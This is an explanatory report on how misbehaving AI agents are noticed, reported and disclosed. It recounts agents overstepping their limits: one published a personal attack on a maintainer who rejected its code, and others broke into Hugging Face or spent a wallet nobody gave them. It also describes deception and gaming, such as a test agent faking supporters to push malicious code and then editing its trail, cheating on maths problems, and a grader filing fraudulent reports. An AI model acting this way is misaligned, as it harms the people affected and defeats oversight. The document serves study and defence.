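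The study shows that these failures can happen, but Shapira and colleagues say they did not set out to estimate how often, since a single example is enough to prove a vulnerability. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. Untrusted people talk to agents on public websites all the time, so the setup is less artificial than it may sound.

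A crowd can easily mistake a possible failure for a typical one, because people share only the attempts that worked. In the Gray Swan contest, about 3.4% of attempts to make an agent break its rules succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance, 100 attempts would produce at least one rule violation 97% of the time. So a screenshot from one of several hundred people baiting an agent is very weak evidence of how the agent normally behaves, though it may still be good evidence of a fault that the developer should fix.

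### When people turn the tools on one another

Mass flagging is an easy way to attack a person, because a site may hide a post or suspend an account before anyone has checked the complaints. In December 2021 Meta reported removing a network in Vietnam whose members had filed hundreds, and sometimes thousands, of false complaints against critics of the government to try to get them thrown off Facebook. Few such cases have been measured, because outsiders can't see who flagged what and the platform decides whether to publish the numbers.

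Coordinated flagging could silence people who report agents. An operator whose agent had been exposed could ask friends to flag posts by the volunteer who reported it as harassment. If a site hides any post that receives ten flags, any ten people can hide a post, even if thousands of readers found it useful.

People can also discredit a critic by calling them a bot. *The New Dehumanization* (Saunders, 2026) treats "bot" as a new insult for political opponents, similar to the older insult of calling them animals. The accusation is hard to answer, partly because a human can post text that AI wrote. Under one post in Scott Shambaugh's series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a commenter promoted software for controlling agents, and another reader took the commenter for an agent advertising its own code. A reply under the commenter's name said that AI had written the comment and most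 of the software, but that the commenter was human. A third reader still found it "painfully obvious" that AI had written the comment.

A false accusation does more harm to a person than to an agent, which can start again under another name. When misbehaving agents are rare, as in the earlier example of flagged accounts, most accusations may be false even if the accusers are sincere.

Rivals could attack an operator by provoking its agent into misbehaving, then reporting the misbehavior without mentioning the provocation. They could also run a badly behaved agent under the operator's name. Neither tactic has been documented so far, but both would take little effort.

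### When one party poses as a crowd

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that agents could create a false appearance of agreement. Their article, published in *Science* in January 2026, defines a malicious swarm as a set of agents that keep lasting identities and work toward a shared goal while varying what they write. The agents also adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms. The researchers combine evidence with forecasts, and they state that their account of the harms to democracy is conditional.

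| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States | Evidence |
| Language models have shifted people's deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings | Evidence |
| Pro-Kremlin networks duplicate articles across hundreds of web domains | Evidence, though the aim of influencing AI training data is an inference |
| One operator could run thousands of personas that simulate agreement | Forecast |
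| Swarms could harass critics until they withdraw from public life | Forecast |
| Swarms could get opponents blacklisted through false reports | Forecast |
| People could use false bot accusations to discredit others | Forecast |

When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a covert campaign on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite this somewhat reassuring result in their article, but argue that human labor limited the campaign and that AI removes the limit. That is plausible for the amount and variety of content, but a campaign that reaches more people won't necessarily persuade them.

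The University of British Columbia news release *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (January 2026) described full-scale swarms as still theoretical, but simple flooding was already happening. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) examined 228,684 Moltbook posts from 28 January to 13 February and found two coordinated spam campaigns, which peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. Anyone watching the site's traffic could have spotted that burst. A swarm that posted slowly and varied its wording would be much harder to distinguish from a group of people who happened to agree.

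### The agent that attacked its reviewer

An agent can also put pressure on the one person whose decision matters. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a software library with about 130 million downloads a month. On 10 February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun used the account crabby-rathbun to propose a small change that would make the library faster. Shambaugh closed the proposal. The project requires a human who can show that they understand any new code, and he had written up this task as an exercise for beginners, which took him longer than making the change himself would have.

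Within eight hours of making the proposal, the agent published an attack on Shambaugh of about 1,100 words on its own blog. It had searched through his past contributions and looked up personal information about him elsewhere. The post accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy, and according to Shambaugh, it presented invented details as fact. The agent then linked to the post in the matplotlib thread with the message "Judge the code, not the coder", which Willison (2026) quoted on his blog the next day. A second post listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable".

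The agent later apologized in the thread and on its blog, but it left the attack online and kept proposing code to other projects.

Shambaugh spent hours that same day drafting a reply. He thought he was unusually well prepared, because he already knew how such agents worked and had removed much of his personal information from the internet. Other developers took his side. Larson (2026), in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers*, called the affair a new type of harassment and noted that matplotlib had a clear policy on AI contributions.

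Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent. He noticed this mostly where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog, and less where readers had seen his account or the full thread. Many of the commenters who sided with the agent were probably judging the dispute from the accuser's summary.

On 13 February the technology site Ars Technica published a story containing quotations that Shambaugh had never written. The site admitted in an editor's note two days later that an AI tool had fabricated them, and it fired the reporter, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. Shambaugh guessed that the tool made up the quotations because his blog blocks AI systems from reading it.

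Strangers may also have interfered with the evidence. When Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research the case, many stopped partway. He attributed this to their safety filters, but two commenters on his forensics post said Claude refused because visitors had covered the agent's pages with a phrase that makes Claude stop responding. One of them also reported seeing many attempts to hijack the agent. If they are right, people who wanted to punish the agent made it harder to investigate.

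The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack and called the project a "social experiment". According to the statement Shambaugh published, the agent had instructions to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. The operator mostly sent replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance, and said their only response to the criticism was to tell the agent to "act more professional".

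The agent had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did. Its personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down if it was right and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh found the instructions remarkably tame, since people usually have to work much harder to get a model to behave badly.

The news site The Decoder reports that the operator apologized, though Shambaugh found the apology half-hearted. The operator never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

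Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. His best evidence is a record of 59 hours of continuous activity, at regular intervals day and night, with the attack published eight hours after it began. The record makes it very unlikely that a person was typing everything, but Shambaugh acknowledges that it can't rule out a single message from the operator during those hours. Someone also launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading. This gave people a financial reason to stage the affair, though he suspects that unconnected opportunists launched it.

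Outsiders are unlikely to learn more. The operator deleted the machine the agent ran on, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). Shambaugh had found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he didn't think a witch hunt would help.

The attack failed, since matplotlib never accepted the code. It could still weaken oversight by making refusals more time-consuming. If one refusal in 50 led to an attack that took 20 hours to deal with, each refusal would take a maintainer an extra 24 minutes on average, which is more time than many small proposals are worth. Nobody knows the actual rate. In November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by AI agents.

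### Fake supporters for malicious code

In July 2026 an agent tried to win over a maintainer with invented supporters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had been running a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

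In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. One posed as "another human user endorsing" the change, according to the AISI statement that Willison quotes. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

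This was a small sybil attack, and it shows why attackers invent supporters. Suppose honest reviewers approve 80% of good code and 40% of bad code. Each independent approval then doubles the odds that the code is good, so five of them would raise a 50% chance to 97%. If one attacker controls all five accounts, the approvals provide no evidence and the chance stays at 50%. A maintainer who can't tell the two situations apart should give little weight to praise from unfamiliar accounts.

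AISI urges caution about what the incident implies. Most of the unauthorized actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so the rate of 10 in 122 runs is a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere. Some of the tasks were misconfigured, so they looked impossible to solve as intended. AISI also can't say how far the agent treated the situation as a fictional test. The maintainers were real people, though, and readers could easily miss that from a headline such as Stanciuc's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (2026).

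A member of the public who was suspicious of the code protected the project by opening it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI discovered the incident through an alert about unusual traffic leaving its own systems, and it admits that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

### What each defense costs

No defense works against every kind of manipulation, and each one burdens some honest people.

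| Defense | Most useful against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum account age | Accounts created for a single attack | Newcomers have to wait |
| Identity checks | One party with many accounts | They exclude some people and endanger others |
| Bridging | Brigades from one side of a dispute | It is slow, and a few well-placed fake accounts can defeat it |
| Rate limits | Floods of posts, flags or appeals | They slow down the busiest volunteers |
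| Evidence rules | Provoked misbehavior and false accusations | Some true reports fail |
| Appeals | Mass flagging and wrongful blocks | They take up reviewers' time |

A minimum account age would have delayed both agents that put pressure on maintainers. Larson estimates that MJ Rathbun published its attack within four days of its deployment, and AISI's agents did all their damage over four days in July. But a patient operator can register accounts months in advance. The rule would also have kept out the beginners for whom matplotlib had reserved the disputed task, and it could not have stopped MJ Rathbun from publishing on its own blog.

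Identity checks make fake crowds harder to create, because an attacker needs a separate person, or a convincing imitation of one, for every account. Schroeder and colleagues think stronger checks are among the most promising defenses but list serious drawbacks. Millions of people online have no identity documents, criminals can hijack verified accounts, and dissidents and whistleblowers may need to stay anonymous. They suggest letting verified people post anonymously, which personhood credentials would also allow. Weak checks achieve little. For example, Moltbook asked only for an X account, which X had not verified, so one person could pose as several owners.

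Bridging gives a small camp as much weight as a large one, which makes the small camp worth infiltrating. Suppose an attacker added one approving account to the camp of 4 that rejected the partisan note in the earlier example. The note's helpfulness would rise to 0.42, even after the penalty for having few ratings, and its viewpoint term would fall to 0.4. Both figures would meet X's thresholds. X's other checks make this harder in practice, and the attacker would first need to build a convincing rating history, which is tedious work that agents are well suited to.

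Rate limits work best when they apply to owners instead of accounts. If Moltbook had allowed each account one post every half hour, the spammers would have needed 5,000 accounts to produce 5,000 posts in a minute. Agent owners on the site had an average of 88 agents each, so 57 of them together could have supplied that many accounts. A rate limit also would not stop a single damaging post, such as the one about Shambaugh.

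Software can look for coordination by finding accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. Schroeder and colleagues favor such detectors because they don't have to judge whether a post is true, but acknowledge that genuine grassroots movements also come in bursts. A site that suppressed every sudden rush of criticism would shield people and organizations that deserved it. Ars Technica's statement about its fabricated quotations, for example, drew more than 1,300 comments, and nothing suggests that those readers were a brigade.

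The most useful evidence rule for reports of misbehavior is to require the whole exchange, including what people wrote to the agent beforehand. Reporters should also disclose how many times they or their group tried to provoke the agent. They could lie about the number, but a full record from the site would expose some of those lies. This rule disadvantages people who come across a real incident and save only a screenshot, though a site could accept their reports as leads without treating them as proof.

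Shambaugh applied a similar rule to anyone who claimed to run MJ Rathbun, asking them to send him a unique key and then post it from one of the agent's accounts. Only someone who controlled an account could do that, so the test would exclude most pranksters, though it couldn't show who had written the agent's instructions. He also published the agent's activity data for others to check and asked GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code, not to delete the account.

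Appeals matter most where a site acts on flags before anyone has reviewed them. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated activity, and to have a process for correcting mistakes. A site could also leave a flagged post visible until a moderator reviews it. This would remove most of the incentive for mass flagging, but harmful posts would stay up longer. An agent can write appeals without tiring, as TomWikiAssist showed on Wikipedia, so a site would be wise to allow one appeal per decision and have someone other than the original moderator read it.

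## What happens after someone reports an agent?

Suppose a volunteer finds an agent filling a small forum with messages and saves the pages. To get the agent stopped, the volunteer could report it to any of five kinds of recipient.

| Recipient | What it can do | Evidence it needs | Must it reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site | Block the account, delete posts, save server logs | Links and times | Rarely |
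| The operator | Stop the agent, explain its instructions | Enough to recognize the agent | No |
| The developer | Search its records, cut off the model, correct a fault | Exact times and text to match against its records | Not usually |
| An incident database | Record the case for later users | Usually a public source | No |
| A regulator | Demand records, investigate, impose penalties | Facts that meet a legal definition | Rarely |

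The site is usually the best place to report an agent, because its administrators can block an account without knowing who runs it. They rarely have to respond. The main exception is in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to acknowledge an electronic notice of illegal content and tell the sender what they decided. But an agent that clutters up a wiki may break the site's rules without breaking the law, and a legal duty achieves little if the owner no longer maintains the site.

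An agent's operator can stop it everywhere at once, but the volunteer who reports it often doesn't know who the operator is. The model's developer may know. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for programmers, explains how customers who build on OpenAI's models can receive safety alerts about their own projects. These alerts come from OpenAI's monitoring, but a developer could use a similar channel to pass on a volunteer's report without revealing the customer's name. However, customers have to subscribe to the alerts, and a hobbyist who leaves an agent unattended for days might never do so.

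A developer can also search its records of what the agent read, wrote and reasoned before it acted. Its staff need exact times, web addresses and some of the agent's text to find the right records among millions, so an undated screenshot is nearly useless.

### What OpenAI knew and when it said so

OpenAI's agents stopped using DseWiki at the start of July 2026, but the public did not learn about them until 4 September. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* that the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters published its story. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but that denial did not address whether anyone else had.

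In a statement posted on X on 5 September, OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the wiki activity, but it gave reasons for its silence. It considered the episode "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It had also treated misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what a model's makers intended, "largely as a research question", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. Research findings normally appear in papers, months later. By contrast, OpenAI handled the attack on Hugging Face as a security incident because the agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

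OpenAI also argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such events. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying it was "past time" to define one and reports that OpenAI was working with dozens of regulators.

These reasons are partly right. A large developer sees odd behavior in training constantly, and if it announced every instance, the serious ones would be hard to pick out. The agents on DseWiki mostly exchanged answers to research questions, which is far less harmful than breaking into a company. But OpenAI's argument is only about publication, and a developer can tell a site's owner privately what happened. Similarity to the Hugging Face incident is also a weak reason not to disclose this one. Someone who knew only about Hugging Face could reasonably have thought it was a one-off, and a second case would have changed their mind.

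Axios reported that agents escaping restrictions and monitoring were adding to concerns that leading AI labs disclose too little about major security incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. If so, the lack of an industry standard for disclosure is a poor excuse, because OpenAI could answer a direct question without one.

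### Disclosure on a schedule

On 16 September OpenAI published a procedure for disclosing misalignment, along with six more incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee may flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams assign to one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Larger investigations, generally of complex cases involving third parties, will take longer. If colleagues decide against disclosure, the employee can appeal to senior leadership.

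The procedure is better than waiting for Reuters to report an incident, but its slowest track is the one most likely to apply to agents on other people's websites. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation on that track ends, but it can also delay details for legal or security reasons. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily because no industry-wide framework existed, and hoped its experience would inform regulation.

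A deadline of this kind can't start until someone at the company notices the problem. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of which had occurred in May or June. The four newest all dated from June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one of these three, a model being tested on 26 June found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent some of the money. OpenAI discovered the payment in September, at least 67 days later, and published the case roughly two to six weeks after that, so most of the delay came before the company knew about the payment.

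That partly answers the charge of concealment, but it raises doubts about how well the company was watching. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts thought basic controls could have prevented a number of these incidents. Chen accepted part of the criticism, saying models had improved faster than OpenAI expected but the company could also do some things better.

A published case can still leave outsiders with little to check. OpenAI rated two of the four new cases "critical". In one of them, a model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The disclosure did not name the website, and OpenAI did not immediately answer when Fortune asked for the name. Naming it might have exposed a weakness that the agency had not fixed. But without the name, a volunteer who has found traces of an agent on a government website can't tell whether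 OpenAI has already reported the same incident.

### More than 100 notices

OpenAI also wrote to the organizations concerned, and had notified more than 100 of them by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). A notice does not necessarily mean that an agent broke in, because OpenAI also sends one when it can't establish whether the information an agent reached was supposed to be public. The company had found no other compromise as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

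OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of records to find these cases, using roughly 7,000 advanced chips at a cost of over $500,000 a day. AI systems picked out possible incidents, and people then examined the evidence. No group of volunteers could have done this, even with permission. The search was unfinished, and OpenAI expected to send more notices.

Some of the notices came late. An agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics website in June, and the authorities heard about it in September. By then a site's owner may have deleted the server logs needed to check the developer's account of what happened, since many sites keep logs for only a few weeks. A prompt notice with few details would therefore be more useful to the owner than a complete one three months later.

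### What databases do with a report

Someone who gets no answer can still try to get the case recorded in one of several public collections. The AI Incident Database groups published reports of the same event under one number. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that builds entries, such as *Autonomous AI Agents on Moltbook Cause Security and Social Harms*, from news stories. A third collection, introduced in Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, gathers complaints from people who use agents. METR, which evaluates AI models, keeps a smaller collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*.

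| Collection | Where entries come from | Who sorts them |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Published reports | Named human editors |
| OECD monitor | News stories | AI writes the summary and explains the classification |
| Reward Hacking in the Wild | Posts on GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong | An AI classifier |
| *Documented AI Agent Incidents* | Mostly public reports, plus two cases that companies shared anonymously | METR, which grades severity |

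The attack on Hugging Face shows how much incident counts depend on a database's method. The AI Incident Database records it as incident 1604, with 12 linked reports and a named editor. The OECD monitor has at least four entries for it, from OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, to OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), dated 6 August. A fifth, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines the attack with the wiki incident. Anyone who treated each OECD entry as a separate incident would count this attack several times, and would see a rise in incidents whenever newspapers became more interested in AI.

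Summaries built from news also repeat the mistakes in the news. The OECD entry on Moltbook describes more than 100,000 autonomous agents interacting without human oversight, although people were directing or impersonating many of the accounts. The monitor warns that its entries are not the OECD's official views. It is fast, however, and the entry on the wiki is dated two days after the first Reuters story. Readers can also trace an entry back to the articles behind it.

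Reward Hacking in the Wild is closer to what a bystander might contribute, because its reports originate with users instead of journalists. It had published 3,607 reports, with the warning that they are "not verified events". A classifier assigns each report to one or more types of misbehavior, and the site publishes only reports it classifies with a confidence of at least 0.9. Because that confidence applies only to the label, a fabricated story about an agent deleting someone's files could score as highly as a true one.

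About 79% of the reports describe negligible damage or losses that the user could recover from. Only 121, or 3.4%, describe severe harm. Overeagerness is the most common specific type, at 43%. Unauthorized communication, the type closest to the message board on DseWiki, accounts for 2%. People mostly report what goes wrong in their own work, so the collection tells us more about what annoys users than about what agents do on abandoned websites.

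Counts like these also depend on how many people report. If people reported 1% of incidents last year and 3% this year, the number of reports would triple even if agents' behavior hadn't changed. The same caution applies to counts from the British observatory that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs under the AI Security Institute. It had collected more than 1,600 user-reported cases from X in 2026, over 300 of them in the latest month, according to PhoneArena's *Rogue AI is out of control* (2026). Growth in that count may reflect both more misbehavior and more posting about it.

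To help decide how much a case matters, METR sorts incidents into four levels by how much oversight someone would have needed to catch or stop the agent. A minor act that only close monitoring could have caught can receive more attention than a damaging but obvious mistake. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents. These collections can't stop an agent, but an entry may help the next person who sees the same username.

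### A hotline for agents

Two hotlines opened in September 2026 for agents that suspect other agents of misbehaving, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research and one of three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, built the first, the AI Contact Hotline. It is for agents with restricted internet access. The second, agenthotline.ai, also accepts reports from people and lets senders make their reports public, according to Сизов (2026), *Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного*.

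An experiment at Google DeepMind gives some reason to think agents would use channels for reporting other agents. Researchers gave 100 agents a series of mathematical problems, and one agent found a loophole that made false solutions count. Cheating spread, and the group "solved" 34 extremely hard problems in 27 minutes. But 24 agents objected to the actions of the 14 cheaters. They checked the fake proofs, warned other agents and complained to the organizers. Some used a tool for reporting software faults because they had no better one. Clark (2026) also notes in *Import AI 472* that the objectors lacked the tools to counter the cheating.

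If no agent both cheated and objected, the other 62 agents did neither, so a hotline can't rely on every agent that sees something to report it. But one report may be enough, and an agent inside a group can see messages that never reach a public page. It can also report within seconds, whereas outsiders took three months to find the agents on DseWiki.

The harder problem is deciding whether to believe the report. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings, according to Forlini. An agent could also be mistaken, or its operator could tell it to accuse a rival's agents. Hotline staff should therefore treat a report as a lead and look for evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's word, such as a page history.

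Operators can also fairly object that an agent that contacts a stranger about its colleagues may reveal private information, and that it may be acting against its operator's intentions, which is itself misbehavior. This objection is weaker if the operator has agreed in advance to let agents use the hotline and has told them what they may include. If an operator refuses, its agents can report only to the people who run them.

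### What the law requires

In the European Union, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the body that supervises them. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act requires only that providers report without undue delay. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed adds deadlines, which start when the provider becomes aware of the incident. Providers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

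OpenAI's claim that no reporting standard existed was therefore too broad, but The Next Web accepts that a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki. It would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported before or after the story broke. Reports under the code go to the authorities, and the volunteers who found the incident have no right to see them.

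California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual in letting the public report AI incidents to the state. The Office of Emergency Services must provide a way for both developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident". Reports include the date, a plain description and the reasons the incident qualifies. Developers of the largest models have 15 days after discovering such an incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional.

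The definition would also exclude most of what volunteers find. It covers injuries or deaths that result from tampering with a model's weights or losing control of it, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An outsider could rarely establish all of this from a page of posts.

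Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like those on the wiki. He wants legislators to expand them, because a voluntary framework binds only the company that adopts it. OpenAI's conduct partly supports him, since the company began disclosing much more after outsiders had exposed it, though it did so without a new law.

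Neither SB 53 nor the European reporting rules require a developer to warn the owner of a website its agent used. Data breach laws usually make whoever held the data responsible for notifying people. If an agent copies users' details from a site, the site may therefore have to tell those users, but it first has to find out about the copying. A rule requiring developers to promptly tell affected sites would fill this gap without anyone having to decide whether the incident was catastrophic.

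The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for securing agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). State attorneys general already have wide powers to investigate companies, and California's was reportedly looking into the Hugging Face attack. Tech Policy Press' *How an AI hotline could help AGs effectively govern AI* proposes a hotline for the public to tell attorneys general about experiences with AI. It concedes that callers may not be typical, and suggests asking for good and neutral experiences as well as complaints. That might show officials what ordinary use looks like, but few people are likely to call when nothing has gone wrong.

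### Publish, or warn first?

Volunteers also have to decide how much to say in public, and when. The usual practice for software flaws is a good starting point. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* covers flaws the company finds in other people's software. Anthropic normally aims to publish details 30 days after reporting a critical or high-severity flaw and 45 days after reporting any other, or sooner if a fix comes out. It aims for seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* sets no fixed timetable, but allows publication if attackers are using the flaw or if the software's owner can't be reached or is unlikely to act.

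A misbehaving agent is like a security flaw that someone is already exploiting, so even a seven-day delay before publication may be too long. DseWiki received about 13,000 edits in its busiest week, but those edits did little damage per hour, and publishing early could have taught other people how to misuse similar sites. The right delay depends on how much harm the agent does each day and how much the published details would help an imitator. An immediate public warning that leaves out the method is justified for an agent that is leaking private data, but not for one that is filling a sandbox with test edits.

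Before privately warning anyone, a volunteer should save the pages in an independent archive. They should then tell the site and the developer, and finally the operator. If the operator hears first, the evidence may disappear, as it did when MJ Rathbun's operator deleted the machine the agent had run on. If the site's owner doesn't answer, the company that hosts the site may be able to reach the owner.

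Archiving can cause harm because agents sometimes post secrets. TechSpot reports that one OpenAI model put a researcher's GitHub access token in a public repository. Anyone who copied that page into a report would have republished a working token. The volunteer should ask the owner to revoke the token and should never try it, even to confirm that it is real. Names, addresses and private messages need the same care, and exposing them is worse in one respect, because nobody can revoke them.

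Redaction makes a report harder to check. The volunteer can keep the original private and publish a hash of it, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. An investigator who later receives the original can compute the code again and confirm that the volunteer changed nothing. The volunteer should add random text to the original before computing the hash. Otherwise, if only a phone number were missing from the public copy, someone could try every possible number until the code matched.

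It is safer for a volunteer to leave a live agent alone if the existing traces are enough for the site to act. The agent may treat a volunteer's message as an instruction and do something harmful, and the volunteer would then share the blame. Its reply may reveal where it is running, as one of the agents on Tencent's cloud did, but it may also repeat whatever the agent has just read. If the traces aren't enough, the volunteer should save everything first, ask only questions that don't invite the agent to do anything, and publish both sides of the exchange.

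Transluce, the laboratory that publishes volunteers' findings, has a responsible disclosure policy, so its contributors don't have to settle these questions alone. Its list of investigations is also a good example of how to word a claim. The short summaries of volunteers' posts state the main uncertainty, where even a journalist who reads no further will see it.

### Could inspection run all the time?

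All of these arrangements begin when somebody happens to notice something, whereas Trestman's working draft, *Open Watchbot Transparency*, proposes continuous inspection. Companies that run high-risk AI would open their systems to "watchbots", AI agents that check whether the systems meet ethical or legal standards and publish what they find. The watchbots would be independent of the companies and open source, so anyone could examine or improve them. Companies would join voluntarily to prove that their services are trustworthy, and the scheme could start without waiting for legislation.

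The idea deals with two of the public's worst handicaps: it sees only public traces, and it gets tired. OpenAI's review of its own records suggests that AI can do the first round of reading on a huge scale, but at a cost of $500,000 a day. A volunteer project could not afford that, so the companies would have to pay for their own inspectors, and the scheme would need a way to stop companies from choosing lenient ones.

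Voluntary membership is a more serious weakness. Suppose the companies that join run 70% of all agents but account for only 20% of the misbehavior, because careful companies are more willing to join. Even perfect watchbots would then catch only one case in five. An anonymous hobbyist like the operator of MJ Rathbun would have little reason to sign up. Cloud providers or large customers could require membership of anyone they do business with, which would reach more operators without a new law. Someone running a model at home could still avoid it.

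If anyone can run a watchbot, a company can also run it privately and adjust its system until it passes, without fixing the behavior the test was meant to find. Keeping some tests secret would help, but it would lose some of the public trust that openness was supposed to earn. Watchbots could also make the same mistakes as the systems they inspect. In the hospital data case, OpenAI's automated grader did not consistently mark the model's conduct as a problem. People would need to check a random sample of the watchbots' decisions, including cases the watchbots had passed.

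Trestman acknowledges that the proposal leaves many problems unsolved, and it deliberately sets no limits on what AI systems may do. A watchbot could therefore publish an accurate report that nobody is obliged to act on, as already happens with reports from human volunteers.

Two other proposals address parts of this. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) pairs incident reporting, by people and by other agents, with "rollbacks" that would help void or undo an agent's actions. The Shared AI Findings Exchange, which a coalition of more than 120 organizations including Nvidia and Cisco proposed in August 2026, would require participating companies to disclose certain incidents and preserve detailed records, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Joining is also voluntary, but the duty to preserve records would help even a volunteer who reports an agent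 months late. A workable system would probably start with preserved records and a named person at each company who has to answer reports, then add watchbots once somebody has the power to act on what they find.

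## Which incidents did the public catch, and which did it miss?

In the table below, the detection lag is the time from the start of the misbehavior until someone recognized that something was wrong, even if they thought the agent was a spammer or a human hacker.

| Incident and start | What the public could see | Who noticed first | Detection lag | When the public learned | Was the operator identified? |
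|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/changemyview experiment, November 2024 | Comments under invented identities | No outsider; the researchers told the moderators | About 4 months | April 2025 | Yes, the researchers came forward |
| TomWikiAssist, March 2026 | Articles and edits | Wikipedia's reviewers | Under a week | March 2026 | Yes, according to Gizmodo |
| Anthropic's test runs, April 2026 | One code package, for about an hour | Anthropic | About 3 months | 30 July 2026 | Yes, Anthropic came forward |
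| RubyGems attack, 11 May 2026 | Hundreds of code packages | RubyGems' security team | 1 day | 12 May; link to OpenAI on 11 September | Outsiders named OpenAI |
| DseWiki, 24 May 2026 | About 18,000 posts | A moderator | 9 days | 4 September 2026 | Yes, OpenAI confirmed it |
| Australian health statistics site, 20 June 2026 | Copies of the agents' requests on another site | Transluce, as far as is known | 95 days, to publication | 23 September 2026 | Outsiders linked it to OpenAI |
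| Hugging Face intrusion, 11 July 2026 | Some records on public services | Hugging Face | About 2 to 5 days | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Yes, OpenAI confirmed it |
| Tencent fleet, 28 September 2026 | Scans and open inboxes | Swarmchasers volunteers | 6 days or less | 4 October 2026 | Yes, Tencent confirmed it |

Members of the public with no role at the affected site noticed the incident first in only two of these cases, the Australian site and the Tencent fleet. In the others, someone who maintained the site or ran the agents noticed first.

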